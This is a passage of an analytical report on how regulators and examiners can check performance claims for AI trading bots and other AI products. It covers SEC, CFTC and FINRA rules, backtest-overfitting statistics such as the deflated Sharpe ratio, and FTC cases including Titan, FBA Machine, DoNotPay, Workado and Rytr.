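Fees can turn a gain into a loss, especially in small accounts. A 212% gain on Pelloway's $500 minimum is $1,060. If the bot costs $99 a month, the customer pays $1,188 in subscriptions over the year and loses $128 overall.

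Even an accurate average return can be positive when customers have lost money, depending on when they paid in. Suppose someone starts with $1,000, gains 50%, adds $10,000 and then loses 10%. The strategy returned 35% over the whole period, because 1.5 times 0.9 is 1.35, but the customer paid in $11,000 and has $10,350, a loss of $650. Fund managers have good reason to report the strategy's return, since they don't control deposits, but it doesn't show whether customers made money.

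The Marketing Rule deals with some of these problems. An adviser that advertises returns before fees must show returns after fees just as prominently, for the same period and by the same method. It must also give results for one, five and ten years, or for the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter. Private funds are exempt from this second requirement. If Pelloway were two years old, it would therefore have to print the 25% beside the 212%.

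The rule is less strict about which fees to deduct. When the SEC adopted it, the agency said that an adviser expecting to charge new customers more than old ones must use the higher fee. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a set of staff answers without legal force, says that the choice of fee depends on the circumstances, including what the advertisement discloses. The stricter reading seems better for a bot whose first users paid a launch discount, because new customers cannot get that price.

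### Rules on hypothetical performance

The examiner must also check whether any account earned the claimed return. The Marketing Rule defines hypothetical performance as results "not actually achieved by any portfolio of the investment adviser". The definition covers model portfolios, backtests, and targeted or projected returns. SEC staff note that results extracted from a group of portfolios may also count as hypothetical, even if the trades were real. For example, someone who picks the best trades from ten accounts produces a record that no customer had.

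An adviser may advertise hypothetical performance only if it adopts and follows policies designed to ensure that the figures are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience. It must also explain the criteria and assumptions behind the calculation and give enough information for that audience to understand the risks and limitations. A message to a single prospective client can count as an advertisement if it contains such figures, but the rule exempts answers to unsolicited requests and some interactive tools that let customers run their own simulations.

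The CFTC relies more on a warning. In 1980 it proposed banning hypothetical results from advertisements by commodity pool operators and trading advisors, but in 1981 it adopted Regulation 4.41, which allows such results if a prescribed statement accompanies them. Sellers can use the National Futures Association's statement or the one in the Code of Federal Regulations, which states that hypothetical results have "certain inherent limitations" and differ from an actual record.

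The CFTC's *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007) tightened the rule by requiring the statement about hypothetical results to appear in "immediate proximity" to them, so a warning on the cover page is not enough. Two commenters wanted an exception for advertisements aimed only at wealthy or professional investors, but the CFTC refused, reasoning that these investors cannot necessarily tell that results are hypothetical without an explanation. The document also repeats a 1981 list of practices the CFTC considers misleading, such as mentioning only successful trades or choosing an unrepresentative period.

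| Rule | Who must follow it | Main condition | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Marketing Rule | Advisers that are, or should be, registered with the SEC | Explain the assumptions, risks and limitations | People to whom the figures are likely to be relevant |
| CFTC Regulation 4.41 | Commodity pool operators and trading advisors, registered or not | Print the prescribed warning beside the figures | Anyone |
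| FINRA Rule 2210, as amended in October 2026 (projections and targets) | Member brokers | Explain the assumptions and risks, and keep a record of the source | Generally not the mass retail public |

Brokers could previously publish projections only in a few settings, such as price targets in research reports. State securities regulators opposed the FINRA amendment unless it included stronger safeguards. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that the regulators' association wanted brokers to show ordinary investors projections only when recommending a particular investment or strategy. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA instead dropped an express requirement for a reasonable basis, along with two disclosures. FINRA still expects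 brokers who pass on someone else's projection to check that the available information supports it. An advertisement like Pelloway's, aimed at anyone with a phone and $500, would probably still break the rule.

### Titan

The SEC's first case under the amended Marketing Rule was against Titan Global Capital Management, a New York adviser that sold investment strategies to the public through a phone app. According to the SEC (2023), Titan advertised "annualized" returns as high as 2,700% for its crypto strategy. The case did not involve AI, but a seller of trading bots could easily produce the same kind of figure.

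According to the SEC order quoted in *5 Takeaways From SEC's First Marketing Rule Action* (Kanter, Monaco and Cruz, 2023), Titan calculated that a hypothetical account, in which no trading had occurred, would have gained 21% between 10 and 31 August 2021. It then assumed that the strategy would earn another 21% every three weeks for a year.

A year has about 17.4 three-week periods. A 21% gain in each, compounded, multiplies the starting amount by about 27.5, a gain of roughly 2,650%. A gain of 21.1% per period would give about 2,700%, so the figures in the order agree apart from rounding. Without compounding, 17.4 gains of 21% would add up to 365%.

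Compounding also magnifies any luck in the original three weeks. If the account had gained 15% in August, six percentage points less than it did, the same method would have produced a return of a little over 1,000%, which is more than 1,600 points lower than the one advertised.

Titan published some caveats, such as that the figure used "short-term results", but readers had to click links labelled "Disclosures" and "Track Record" to find them. Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First "Marketing Rule" Action* (2023) lists what the advertisements left out, including the three-week period, the lack of any real trading, and whether Titan had deducted fees. The advertisements also left out how likely Titan thought it was that the 21% return would continue. Customers could open an account with $100, and probably no footnote would have made the 2,700% figure useful to them.

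The SEC also charged Titan over matters unrelated to returns, including what it told clients about who held their crypto. Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $1,050,052 in total. The SEC's *Order Authorizing the Transfer to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025) reports that the money compensated 19,164 investors for 99.99% of their losses.

In 2024, the SEC fined five advisers for advertising hypothetical performance without the required policies to ensure it was relevant to the intended audience. Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule* notes that most enforcement actions under the rule have involved hypothetical performance.

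### Accuracy and profit

Cryptoaiml advertised signals with 98% accuracy. Suppose the signals are right 98% of the time, but a customer gains $1 when a signal is right and loses $60 when it is wrong. Over 100 trades, the customer gains $98 and loses $120, an average loss of $0.22 a trade before fees.

A seller can achieve a 98% hit rate without predicting anything. Suppose a bot buys, sells as soon as it is $1 ahead, and otherwise holds until it is $60 behind. If the price moves up and down at random in small steps, the bot reaches the $1 gain first 60 times out of 61, or 98.4% of the time. On average, the rare losses exactly cancel out the gains, so the customer loses money after trading costs. An examiner should therefore ask for the average win and the average loss, and check whether the seller counts losing trades that are still open.

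The number of trades matters too. If 49 of 50 signals were right, the measured accuracy is 98%, but the true accuracy could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy (0.98), n is the number of signals (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 90% to 99.6%. With the payoffs above, a trader would lose more than $5 a trade on average at the bottom of that range and gain about 75 cents at the top. Even with 980 correct signals out of 1,000, the interval is 96.9% to 98.7%, which includes the break-even point of 98.4%.

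A perfect record can be partly luck. A bot that loses on 2% of its trades has a 36% chance of making 50 trades without a loss. This calculation assumes that the outcome of each trade is independent of the others. If a bot buys 50 crypto tokens on the same afternoon and they all rise together, that is closer to one correct prediction than to 50.

### Tips that only some people see

The Wilson interval doesn't help if the seller chooses which predictions people see. For example, a seller could send a tip to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise tomorrow and half that it will fall. The next day, the seller drops the 512 who got the wrong tip and splits the rest in the same way. After ten days, one person has received ten correct tips in a row without the seller predicting anything, and may well be ready to hand over their savings.

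That person cannot discover the trick by studying the ten tips, because each was a real prediction made before the event. An examiner needs every message the sender sent to every recipient. A seller with an honest record could make this check easy by publishing each prediction, with the time, in one place where nobody can delete it.

The same thing happens without a dishonest sender. If 1,024 people run signal groups and all of them guess, we should expect one to start with ten correct calls. That person may believe in their method, and people are more likely to hear about them than about the other 1,023.

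### Choosing the best of many backtests

Developers rarely run only one backtest. They try buying after three rising days, then four, then five, add a filter for news, drop the worst-performing shares, and keep the best version. A program can try thousands of versions overnight. Each calculation may be correct, but the best version did well partly because it happened to fit chance events in the years tested.

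These contests usually score strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return (how much it varies). A strategy that beats cash by an average of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. To turn a daily ratio into a yearly one, analysts multiply it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year.

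SEC staff allow an adviser to advertise a Sharpe ratio calculated before fees if the ad discloses this and shows the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees at least as prominently. Choosing the best result from many tested strategies is a bigger problem than leaving out fees. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 independent strategies on one year of data, and none of them reflects any skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. If their daily returns are also independent and follow a bell curve, the measured ratios will have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about 1. The best of the 1,000 will on average show a ratio of about 3.2, which few professional investors ever come close to sustaining.

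With five years of data instead of one, the expected best of the 1,000 would fall to about 1.4. Real backtests are also rarely independent, because rules such as buying after three rising days and buying after four produce many of the same trades. If 1,000 versions behave like 30 independent ones, the expected best for one year falls to about 2.0, which would still look excellent in an advertisement.

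Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction for this selection, and also for returns that do not follow a bell curve. It takes two steps. The first calculates the ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

The second asks how convincingly the chosen strategy beats it:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + ((k − 1)/4) × SR²)]

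| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DSR | The deflated Sharpe ratio, a number between 0 and 1 |
| SR | The chosen strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, such as per day |
| SR₀ | The highest ratio to expect from N strategies without skill |
| V | The variance of the measured ratios across all the strategies tried |
| N | The number of independent strategies tried |
| T | The number of returns in the record, such as 252 days |
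| s | Skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains |
| k | Kurtosis, which is higher when extreme results are more common; it is 3 for a bell curve |
| Φ, Φ⁻¹ | The cumulative normal distribution and its inverse |
| γ, e | Two constants, about 0.577 and 2.718 |

Suppose Pelloway's best backtest has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.5, based on 252 days of normally distributed returns. If Pelloway never tried another strategy, SR₀ is zero and the deflated ratio is above 0.999. If it was the best of 1,000 independent strategies whose Sharpe ratios vary as much as chance alone would predict, the deflated ratio is about 0.60, well below the usual statistical standard of 0.95. The same backtest is therefore either very strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many strategies Pelloway tried, which is not in the advertisement.

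The formula also penalises a bot like the one that wins $1 or loses $60. That bot's trades have a skewness of about −6.9, which makes its measured Sharpe ratio much less reliable than that of a strategy with symmetrical returns.

Harvey (2013) describes a related method that reduces a reported Sharpe ratio (a "haircut") according to how many tests came before it. Both methods are hard to apply in practice because only the developer knows how many strategies failed. The Marketing Rule requires an adviser to explain its criteria and assumptions and to keep the records behind an advertised figure, but its text does not mention discarded trials, so a firm could argue that they were never part of the calculation. The SEC could make a modest improvement by stating that an audience needs to know how many strategies were tried.

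Developers can reduce the problem by setting aside some years of data and testing the finished strategy on them once. But if the strategy fails and they adjust it and test it on those years again, they are using those years to select the strategy too. Another complication is that a language model may have been trained on text about the test years.

### What happens after the backtest

Studies that follow strategies past the end of their backtests find large declines in performance. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms, built by users of the online platform Quantopian, with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The gap between backtested and later performance tended to be larger when users had run more backtests, as would be expected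 if they were selecting the best results.

Backtests by professional developers can also overstate live performance. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) examined 215 strategies that investment banks had promoted to clients. The median drop in Sharpe ratio from backtest to live use was 73%. The most complex strategies had the largest drops, which weakens the case of sellers who present complexity as an advantage.

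Selection explains only part of the decline. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 patterns that academics had reported in share returns. Returns were 26% lower than in the original data after that data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the extra decline to investors who read the research and traded on it.

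None of these studies is about bots sold to the public, and the Quantopian comparison used simulated trades. If anything, I expect public products to do worse, because their sellers have more freedom to choose which backtest to publish.

### How long a live record has to be

Sellers can fairly object that it is unreasonable to expect a long live trading record from a new product. The table shows how long a strategy must trade to have a 50% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio different from zero at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that its developer chose it in advance and its returns follow a bell curve.

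| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Live record needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 15 years |
| 1 | About 4 years |
| 2 | About 1 year |
| 3 | About 5 months |

A ratio of 0.5 would be respectable. No start-up can wait 15 years to advertise, and by then it would have replaced its software many times. A rule that required a 15-year record would keep out honest newcomers and protect established firms.

But larger claims take less time to test, so a seller has less excuse for not testing them. Pelloway says that it predicts the market's direction correctly 87% of the time. If its true accuracy is 52%, it should get about 26 of its next 50 daily predictions right. The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 39% to 65%, so ten weeks of predictions would be enough to reject the advertised figure.

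A few weeks of live trading can also show whether the backtest was realistic. The examiner runs the backtest on the same days and compares it with the broker's records, trade by trade. If the live bot made different trades, the backtest tested a different strategy. If it made the same trades at worse prices, the difference is a cost that the backtest left out. A cost of 0.1% of the account on each trade would reduce the account's value by about 22% over 250 trades.

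A short trading record cannot rule out rare, large losses. After 100 trades without a loss, the true loss rate could still be about 3%. The bot that wins $1 or loses $60 on each trade makes money only if it loses on fewer than about 1.6% of trades. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take more than 180 consecutive trades without a loss, and more still if the trades tend to win and lose together.

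So a new seller can honestly advertise "31 of 50 daily predictions correct since 1 June, with every prediction published in advance", along with what customers earned after fees in that time. It does not yet have enough results to support a yearly return figure, such as the one Titan extrapolated from its first three weeks.

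## Checking income promises and claims of expert performance

Like the SEC under its Marketing Rule, the FTC could challenge Pelloway's 87% accuracy claim without testing the bot. If Pelloway had no evidence for the claim when it published the advertisement, the advertisement was illegal, even if the bot later proves to be right 87% of the time.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The rule comes from a 1972 FTC decision about a sunburn treatment. Pfizer had advertised that the product anaesthetised the nerves in sunburned skin, and the FTC decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before making it, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2021). *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note from the time, points out that the rule applies to true claims as well as false ones.

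A true claim can break a law against deception if the seller was only guessing, because the claim misleads people into thinking the seller had grounds for it. The FTC (1984) explains in a policy statement that a factual claim implies such grounds, and that consumers would trust the claim less if they knew the seller had none.

The evidence a seller needs depends partly on the advertisement. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have tests that support it. If the advertisement does not suggest a particular kind of evidence, the FTC weighs six factors, which largely repeat those in the Pfizer decision. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) describes this as essentially a cost-benefit analysis. The table applies the six factors to Pelloway's promise that customers can "earn $3,000 a month while you sleep".

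| Factor | Pelloway's promise |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | An exact sum of money, which buyers cannot check before they pay |
| Product | Software that trades with customers' savings |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Customers may lose their savings, borrow to invest or give up a job |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Customers learn about a bot that would be worth a great deal to them |
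| Cost of getting evidence | Low, because brokers already record every trade |
| Evidence that experts would expect | Earnings after fees for all customers, including those who left |

The fourth factor can favour the advertiser, because a strict standard could keep helpful information from the public when true claims are very useful and evidence is expensive. Pelloway can't make that argument, because it could collect its customers' results cheaply. If it is too new to have customers, it has no basis for claims about what customers earn.

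The FTC may consider evidence that emerges after an advertiser makes a claim only when deciding whether to sue, judging the quality of the earlier evidence, or choosing the terms of an order. An advertiser whose unsupported claim turns out to be true will therefore often avoid a lawsuit, but the FTC can still sue.

The FTC usually asks for a company's evidence privately, by letter or formal demand. Its complaints then tend to allege in a single count that a claim was either false or misleading, or unsubstantiated. This makes the case easier to win, but when the company settles, the public may never learn whether the claim was false or only unsupported.

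### Online shops that promised passive income

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff called three of them "oldies but not-so-goodies". These three were against sellers of online shops who used AI to promote a kind of scheme the FTC already knew well.

The case against FBA Machine had begun that June. According to the FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), Bratislav Rozenfeld started selling shops on Amazon and Walmart in February 2021 under the name Passive Scaling. The company would choose the products, handle the orders and share the profits, while the client would mainly provide money. Clients typically paid an initial fee of between $30,000 and $500,000 and also needed access to at least $15,000 for stock. They paid another company $99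 a month for software, without being told that Rozenfeld controlled it.

Sales agents showed buyers a spreadsheet that forecast $230,822 in profit over two years from one Amazon shop with $35,000 to spend on stock. The forecast assumed sales of about $2.1 million, of which the client would keep 11%. According to the FTC, about 76% of Passive Scaling's 461 known Amazon clients had total sales of $60,000 or less. At that 11% margin, $60,000 in sales would leave a client with about $6,600, far less than the fee.

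These figures don't show how long each shop had been open, but most Passive Scaling clients should have had at least a year. The company advertised its shops for nearly two years from February 2021, and the FTC counted sales until March 2024. Passive Scaling claimed that "most of our clients hit six-figure monthly revenues within 12-16 months", but a shop with $60,000 in total sales cannot have had a six-figure month. A seller could more fairly object that the 42 known clients of FBA Machine, the name Rozenfeld adopted around June 2023, had little time to succeed, because they had nine months at most.

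FBA Machine claimed to use AI software, including an "AI-Powered Repricing Tool". The FTC's case rests on what buyers earned, the lack of evidence for the earnings promises, and the threats that discouraged buyers from complaining. The FTC mentions the tool but does not allege that it was fake, and the earnings claims would have been false even if the tool had worked very well.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) describes a similar business, Ascend Ecom. It had also been selling shops since 2021, and it also showed buyers a calculator that forecast over $200,000 in profit in two years from one Amazon shop. Ascend was already promising easy income before it added AI to its sales pitch in about 2023, and it later claimed to have built an AI tool itself.

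Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training and ready-made shops, and encouraged people to build an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire". The FTC alleges that the company had no evidence for its claim that clients could make $10,000 a month.

| | FBA Machine and Passive Scaling | Ascend Ecom | Ecommerce Empire Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Over $200,000 profit in two years from one Amazon shop | Over $200,000 profit in two years from one Amazon shop | $10,000 a month |
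| Price | Typically $30,000 to $500,000 at Passive Scaling; $35,000 for FBA Machine's full service; stock and monthly fees extra | Typically $30,000 to $80,000, plus stock and monthly fees | Almost $2,000 for training; as much as $35,000 for a shop |
| What known clients sold | Passive Scaling: 76% sold $60,000 or less, and 14% of shops sold nothing. FBA Machine: 86% sold $15,000 or less, and 12% of shops sold nothing | Of 74 clients, 42% sold less than $5,000, including 19% who sold nothing | Many buyers complained that their shops made little or no money |
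| Outcome | Ban; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended | Ban; $25 million judgment, partly suspended | Ban; assets go towards refunds |

The sales figures in the table do not subtract the cost of the goods. The FTC alleges that in all or most cases at the first two businesses, stock and fees used up most or all of the revenue. It estimates that consumers lost at least $15.9 million to FBA Machine and Passive Scaling and at least $25 million to Ascend. All three cases ended in agreed orders, which the FTC described in separate announcements on FBA Machine, Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders. The Ascend defendants did not admit liability, according to Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025).

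### What buyers could have checked

The Business Opportunity Rule requires sellers to give buyers the kind of evidence that would have exposed these schemes. A seller that advertises earnings must state when buyers earned that amount, and the number and percentage of buyers who earned at least that much. The seller must also provide contact details for earlier buyers and disclose recent fraud lawsuits. The FTC alleges that neither FBA Machine nor Ascend complied.

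Ascend refused some requests for references and answered others with a list of three to ten names. Most of the phone numbers on these lists were inactive, and some of the supposed customers were employees or associates of the company. A buyer is therefore better off asking for a list of every client from a particular period and choosing whom to call.

Online reviews were also unreliable. Passive Scaling's contract banned criticism even if it was "factually true", and the company warned one client of a penalty of over $25,000. After another client criticised Ascend, his spouse received a text with a picture of a severed head and details about their child. Some clients took down their reviews, so later buyers saw a better record than the companies deserved.

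Both companies also promised to refund the initial fee if a shop failed to earn it back, and told buyers that this made the purchase "risk free". Around October 2023, Passive Scaling paused refunds for 120 days, saying it planned to pay them from the profits of current clients. This meant that refunds for failed shops depended on current clients' shops making money.

FBA Machine stated in its slides that the average independent seller on Amazon had about $160,000 in yearly revenue. Even if this is correct, it describes Amazon sellers in general rather than FBA Machine's buyers. A company that sells business opportunities may use industry figures only if it has written evidence that its own buyers typically do at least as well.

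### Click Profit and Air AI

The FTC kept bringing such cases after the change of administration in January 2025. In March 2025 it sued Click Profit, which promised "passive income" from online shops. The FTC alleged that Click Profit falsely claimed to use advanced AI and to have exclusive partnerships with brands such as Nike and Disney. The complaint against FBA Machine did not allege that the AI claim itself was false. The proposed Click Profit settlements include judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, both partly suspended. They also prohibit false claims about the use of AI, so if the defendants start another kind of business, the FTC can act on a false AI claim without also finding a false income promise.

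In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold to small businesses and entrepreneurs. LexBlog (2025) reports that the FTC accused the company of making false or unsubstantiated earnings claims, falsely promising full refunds and misrepresenting its ability to deliver results. The buyers already had some business experience, but much like people buying their first online shop, they could not see how earlier customers had done.

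### Why the shops resemble trading bots

Sellers of trading bots and automated shops both promise an income with little work from the buyer. They advertise a secret method, show a few large results and collect fees whether or not the buyer profits. Several sellers of automated shops advertised revenue instead of profit. Passive Scaling, for example, displayed a shop with $100,600 of sales in 30 days. At the 11% margin in the company's own spreadsheet, the client would have earned about $11,000.

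The spreadsheet forecast a profit of about $355,000 from each shop before Passive Scaling took its management fee of about $124,000. If the company had believed this forecast, it could have paid the $35,000 for inventory itself and kept the whole profit, without needing clients. The owner of a bot that reliably beats the market would likewise have reason to trade with it privately rather than rent it out.

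Amazon and Walmart keep their own sales records, which makes the shops easier to investigate than a fake trading platform, where investigators might have to rely on the seller's figures. But a shop's buyer can lose more. Amazon or Walmart can suspend a shop for breaking their rules and lock its earnings, leaving the owner with credit card debt for the stock. Someone who rents a bot for an ordinary brokerage account and doesn't borrow can usually lose only the money in the account and the fees.

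### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", an AI service that produced legal documents and advice. The FTC objected that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. According to the complaint, as Gizmodo quotes it, employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of the legal features, and the company had not employed or retained any lawyers to test them.

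In a letter to a member of the public, the FTC (2025) describes DoNotPay's claim that its service operated like a human lawyer as unsubstantiated. The claim invited customers to compare the service with a human lawyer, but DoNotPay had not made that comparison itself, so the FTC did not need to find a badly written contract or a customer who lost a case.

DoNotPay could have tested its service fairly simply by having both it and licensed lawyers prepare the documents for 200 ordinary disputes. Experienced lawyers would then grade the documents without knowing which came from the service. They would need to count serious errors separately, because a service that usually writes well but misses one filing deadline in 20 could get a good average grade and still ruin some customers' cases. The quality of the service's advice would need a separate test, because the document grades would reveal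 little about it.

If each dispute took the lawyers three hours at $300 an hour, their work would cost $180,000, not counting the graders' pay. That is a lot for a start-up, though DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. It could also have avoided the expense by advertising a tool that drafts letters, without comparing it to lawyers.

Some of DoNotPay's claims were suspicious even without a test. It offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, and the FTC alleges that this did not work. Gizmodo reports that a favourable press quotation came from a Los Angeles Times website where high school students publish their own writing.

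The order, which became final in February 2025, prohibits DoNotPay from claiming that its service can replace any professional service unless it has evidence. It binds only DoNotPay, but the reasoning applies equally to an "AI financial adviser". A firm that uses this phrase should know how its recommendations compare with those human advisers give the same clients. A better model makes the claim more likely to be true, but the firm still has to test the service it sells.

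### Workado's accuracy claim

Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. That figure measures something different from the 53% test result that news reports and lawyers often compare it with.

According to the FTC's complaint, Workado's tool used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and published for free. They named it "RoBERTa-academic-detector" and trained it on abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that its tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and other material, and that it could also recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained the model on none of these.

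| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text, as Workado advertised it | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic | 74.5% |
| Share of the non-academic AI text that the model recognised as AI | 53.2% |

The 98.3% should therefore be compared with 74.5%, since both are the share of all texts that the model classified correctly. The 53.2% covers only AI-written texts. The FTC calls the tool "barely better than a coin toss" for customers who want to know whether their AI-written marketing would be detected. That is reasonable, because the texts those customers submit are AI-written. It would be unfair to describe the whole tool that way, because a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing.

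The difference matters because accuracy depends on what customers submit. Suppose that the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The model must then have classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly. Its accuracy for any other mix is:

accuracy = (share of AI texts × 0.532) + (share of human texts × 0.958)

The accuracy is about 57% if 90% of the texts come from AI and about 92% if only 10% do. A seller could choose either mix and report the result truthfully, so an examiner should ask for the error rate on each kind of text as well as the overall figure.

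The students properly tested the model on texts it had not seen in training, and they published the weak results along with the strong one. Workado used only the strong result and did not test the model on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. Anyone checking the claim could have compared the description of the students' test data with Workado's description of its customers.

A trading bot can fail in the same way. If Pelloway measures the bot's accuracy on shares in the 100 largest US companies but customers use it to trade small crypto tokens, they can learn very little from the test. Those shares trade in large volumes at fairly steady prices, while a single customer's order can move the price of a small token. The result may also be out of date if Pelloway has changed the model since the test.

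Workado settled, and the FTC issued its final order in August 2025. The order requires evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well Workado's detection products work, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Workado must also post a description of that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making the claim. This would be a good requirement for sellers of trading bots too. Few customers would read the description, but competitors and journalists could. A seller that had to disclose that it tested its product on academic abstracts would also find it harder to advertise that product to marketers.

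### Cleo AI

Cleo AI is a consumer finance app that offers cash advances. Although the app has AI in its name, the FTC sued over its claims about the money available to customers and over how hard it made cancelling a subscription. Cleo agreed to a settlement, which the FTC filed with the complaint.

To check such claims, investigators can compare the advertised advances with the amounts customers received and try to cancel a subscription themselves. They do not need to know whether the app uses a language model or a table of limits. The case is not evidence that AI products fail to work as advertised.

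### Rytr and liability for supplying a tool

The case against Rytr, one of five in Operation AI Comply, concerned customer reviews generated by the company's AI writing assistant, not false claims by the company about its product. A subscriber could type a few words and receive a detailed review that included details unrelated to what they had typed. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had used the tool to produce tens of thousands of reviews.

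The FTC argued that Rytr gave its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. It also argued that offering the service was unfair in itself, because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. The commissioners voted 3-2 to bring the case and 5-0 on each of the other four. Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, considered the harm speculative and thought the case stretched the law in a way that could hurt innovation.

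By December 2025 Ferguson was chair, and he and Mark Meador were the only two commissioners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). On 22 December they set aside the order against Rytr, with the company's consent. Inside Privacy reports that they concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of section 5, that the order did not benefit consumers, and that it therefore placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had told the FTC to review its existing orders for such burdens, and the Rytr order was the first the FTC set aside as a result.

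Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's director of consumer protection, argued against condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird). That principle is sensible for a general writing assistant, which a real customer might use to write an honest review. It is less convincing for a feature that adds invented details, or for a subscriber who generates thousands of reviews. But the FTC described those reviews only as "potentially containing false information". Its case against Rytr would have been much stronger if it had matched some of them to published reviews by subscribers who had never used the products.

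The decision makes it harder to sue a company for supplying a tool that other people misuse. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls such a product unfair. The decision does not protect a company that lies about its own product. The FTC said when it set aside the order that it would still pursue those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. The same Commission had approved the settlements with FBA Machine, Ascend and Click Profit without a dissenting vote.

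If the organisers of a fake investment club used a general chatbot to write their professor's daily messages, the FTC would be unlikely, after Rytr, to sue the chatbot's maker merely for supplying it. But if the maker had advertised that the chatbot picks winning shares 98% of the time, it would need evidence for that claim, whoever its customers were. A company that gives its resellers a slide with invented profits would be a harder case, because the resellers are the ones who show it to the public. The FTC could probably still hold the company responsible, since it wrote the false claim.

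## Checking claims about capable AI models that keep changing

Most sellers in the cases so far had no AI, gave it a minor role or never tested it properly. Now suppose that Pelloway replaces its neural network with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, rented from a leading AI company. It builds an agent, which is software that sends the model prices and news, prompts it for trades and passes its answers to a broker. Pelloway then advertises, "Our AI agent beats the market".

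If an examiner traces trades back from the broker's records and finds that the AI agent's model chose them, the examiner still has to find out whether the agent beats the market, for which customers, and with which version of the model.

### A model from another company

The supplier made the agent's model, while Pelloway wrote its instructions, chose the data it receives and limited what it may trade. The supplier's test scores describe the model under the supplier's own conditions. Pelloway needs evidence about the whole agent, because that is what customers buy. Relying on the supplier's scores would be similar to Workado's mistake of advertising a score that students had measured on academic text.

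Replacing an AI model with a closely related one can greatly change the results. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reran a published trading agent called FinMem over six months from October 2022. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, it gained 20% on Tesla shares and lost 7% on Microsoft. With GPT-4o, it gained 5% on Tesla and 13% on Microsoft. FinMem's developers had reported gains of 62% on Tesla and 23% on Microsoft.

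A model's results can also depend on its settings. Many current models let users choose a reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models write programs that pick Chinese shares, then ran the programs on 2024 prices. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 29.4% at its lowest effort, gained 4.4% at medium and lost 4.0% at the highest. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck explains part of the gap. Even so, an advertisement that gives only the model's name does not fully identify the product, because it omits the effort setting.

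Suppliers also retire models and release new ones several times a year. If Pelloway tests its agent in January and switches models in April, the January results describe a product it no longer sells. Even if the new model is better at most things, that is weak evidence that it trades better. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models trade 15 US shares at live prices for 50 trading days. They compared the returns with each model's score on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found a rank correlation of 0.054, which is practically none. All 21 models had positive returns, but *LiveTradeBench* does not list an index's return for the same days, so the results do not show that any model beat the market. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), a report on another live contest with simulated money, also concludes that skill at explaining finance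 does not guarantee profitable trading.

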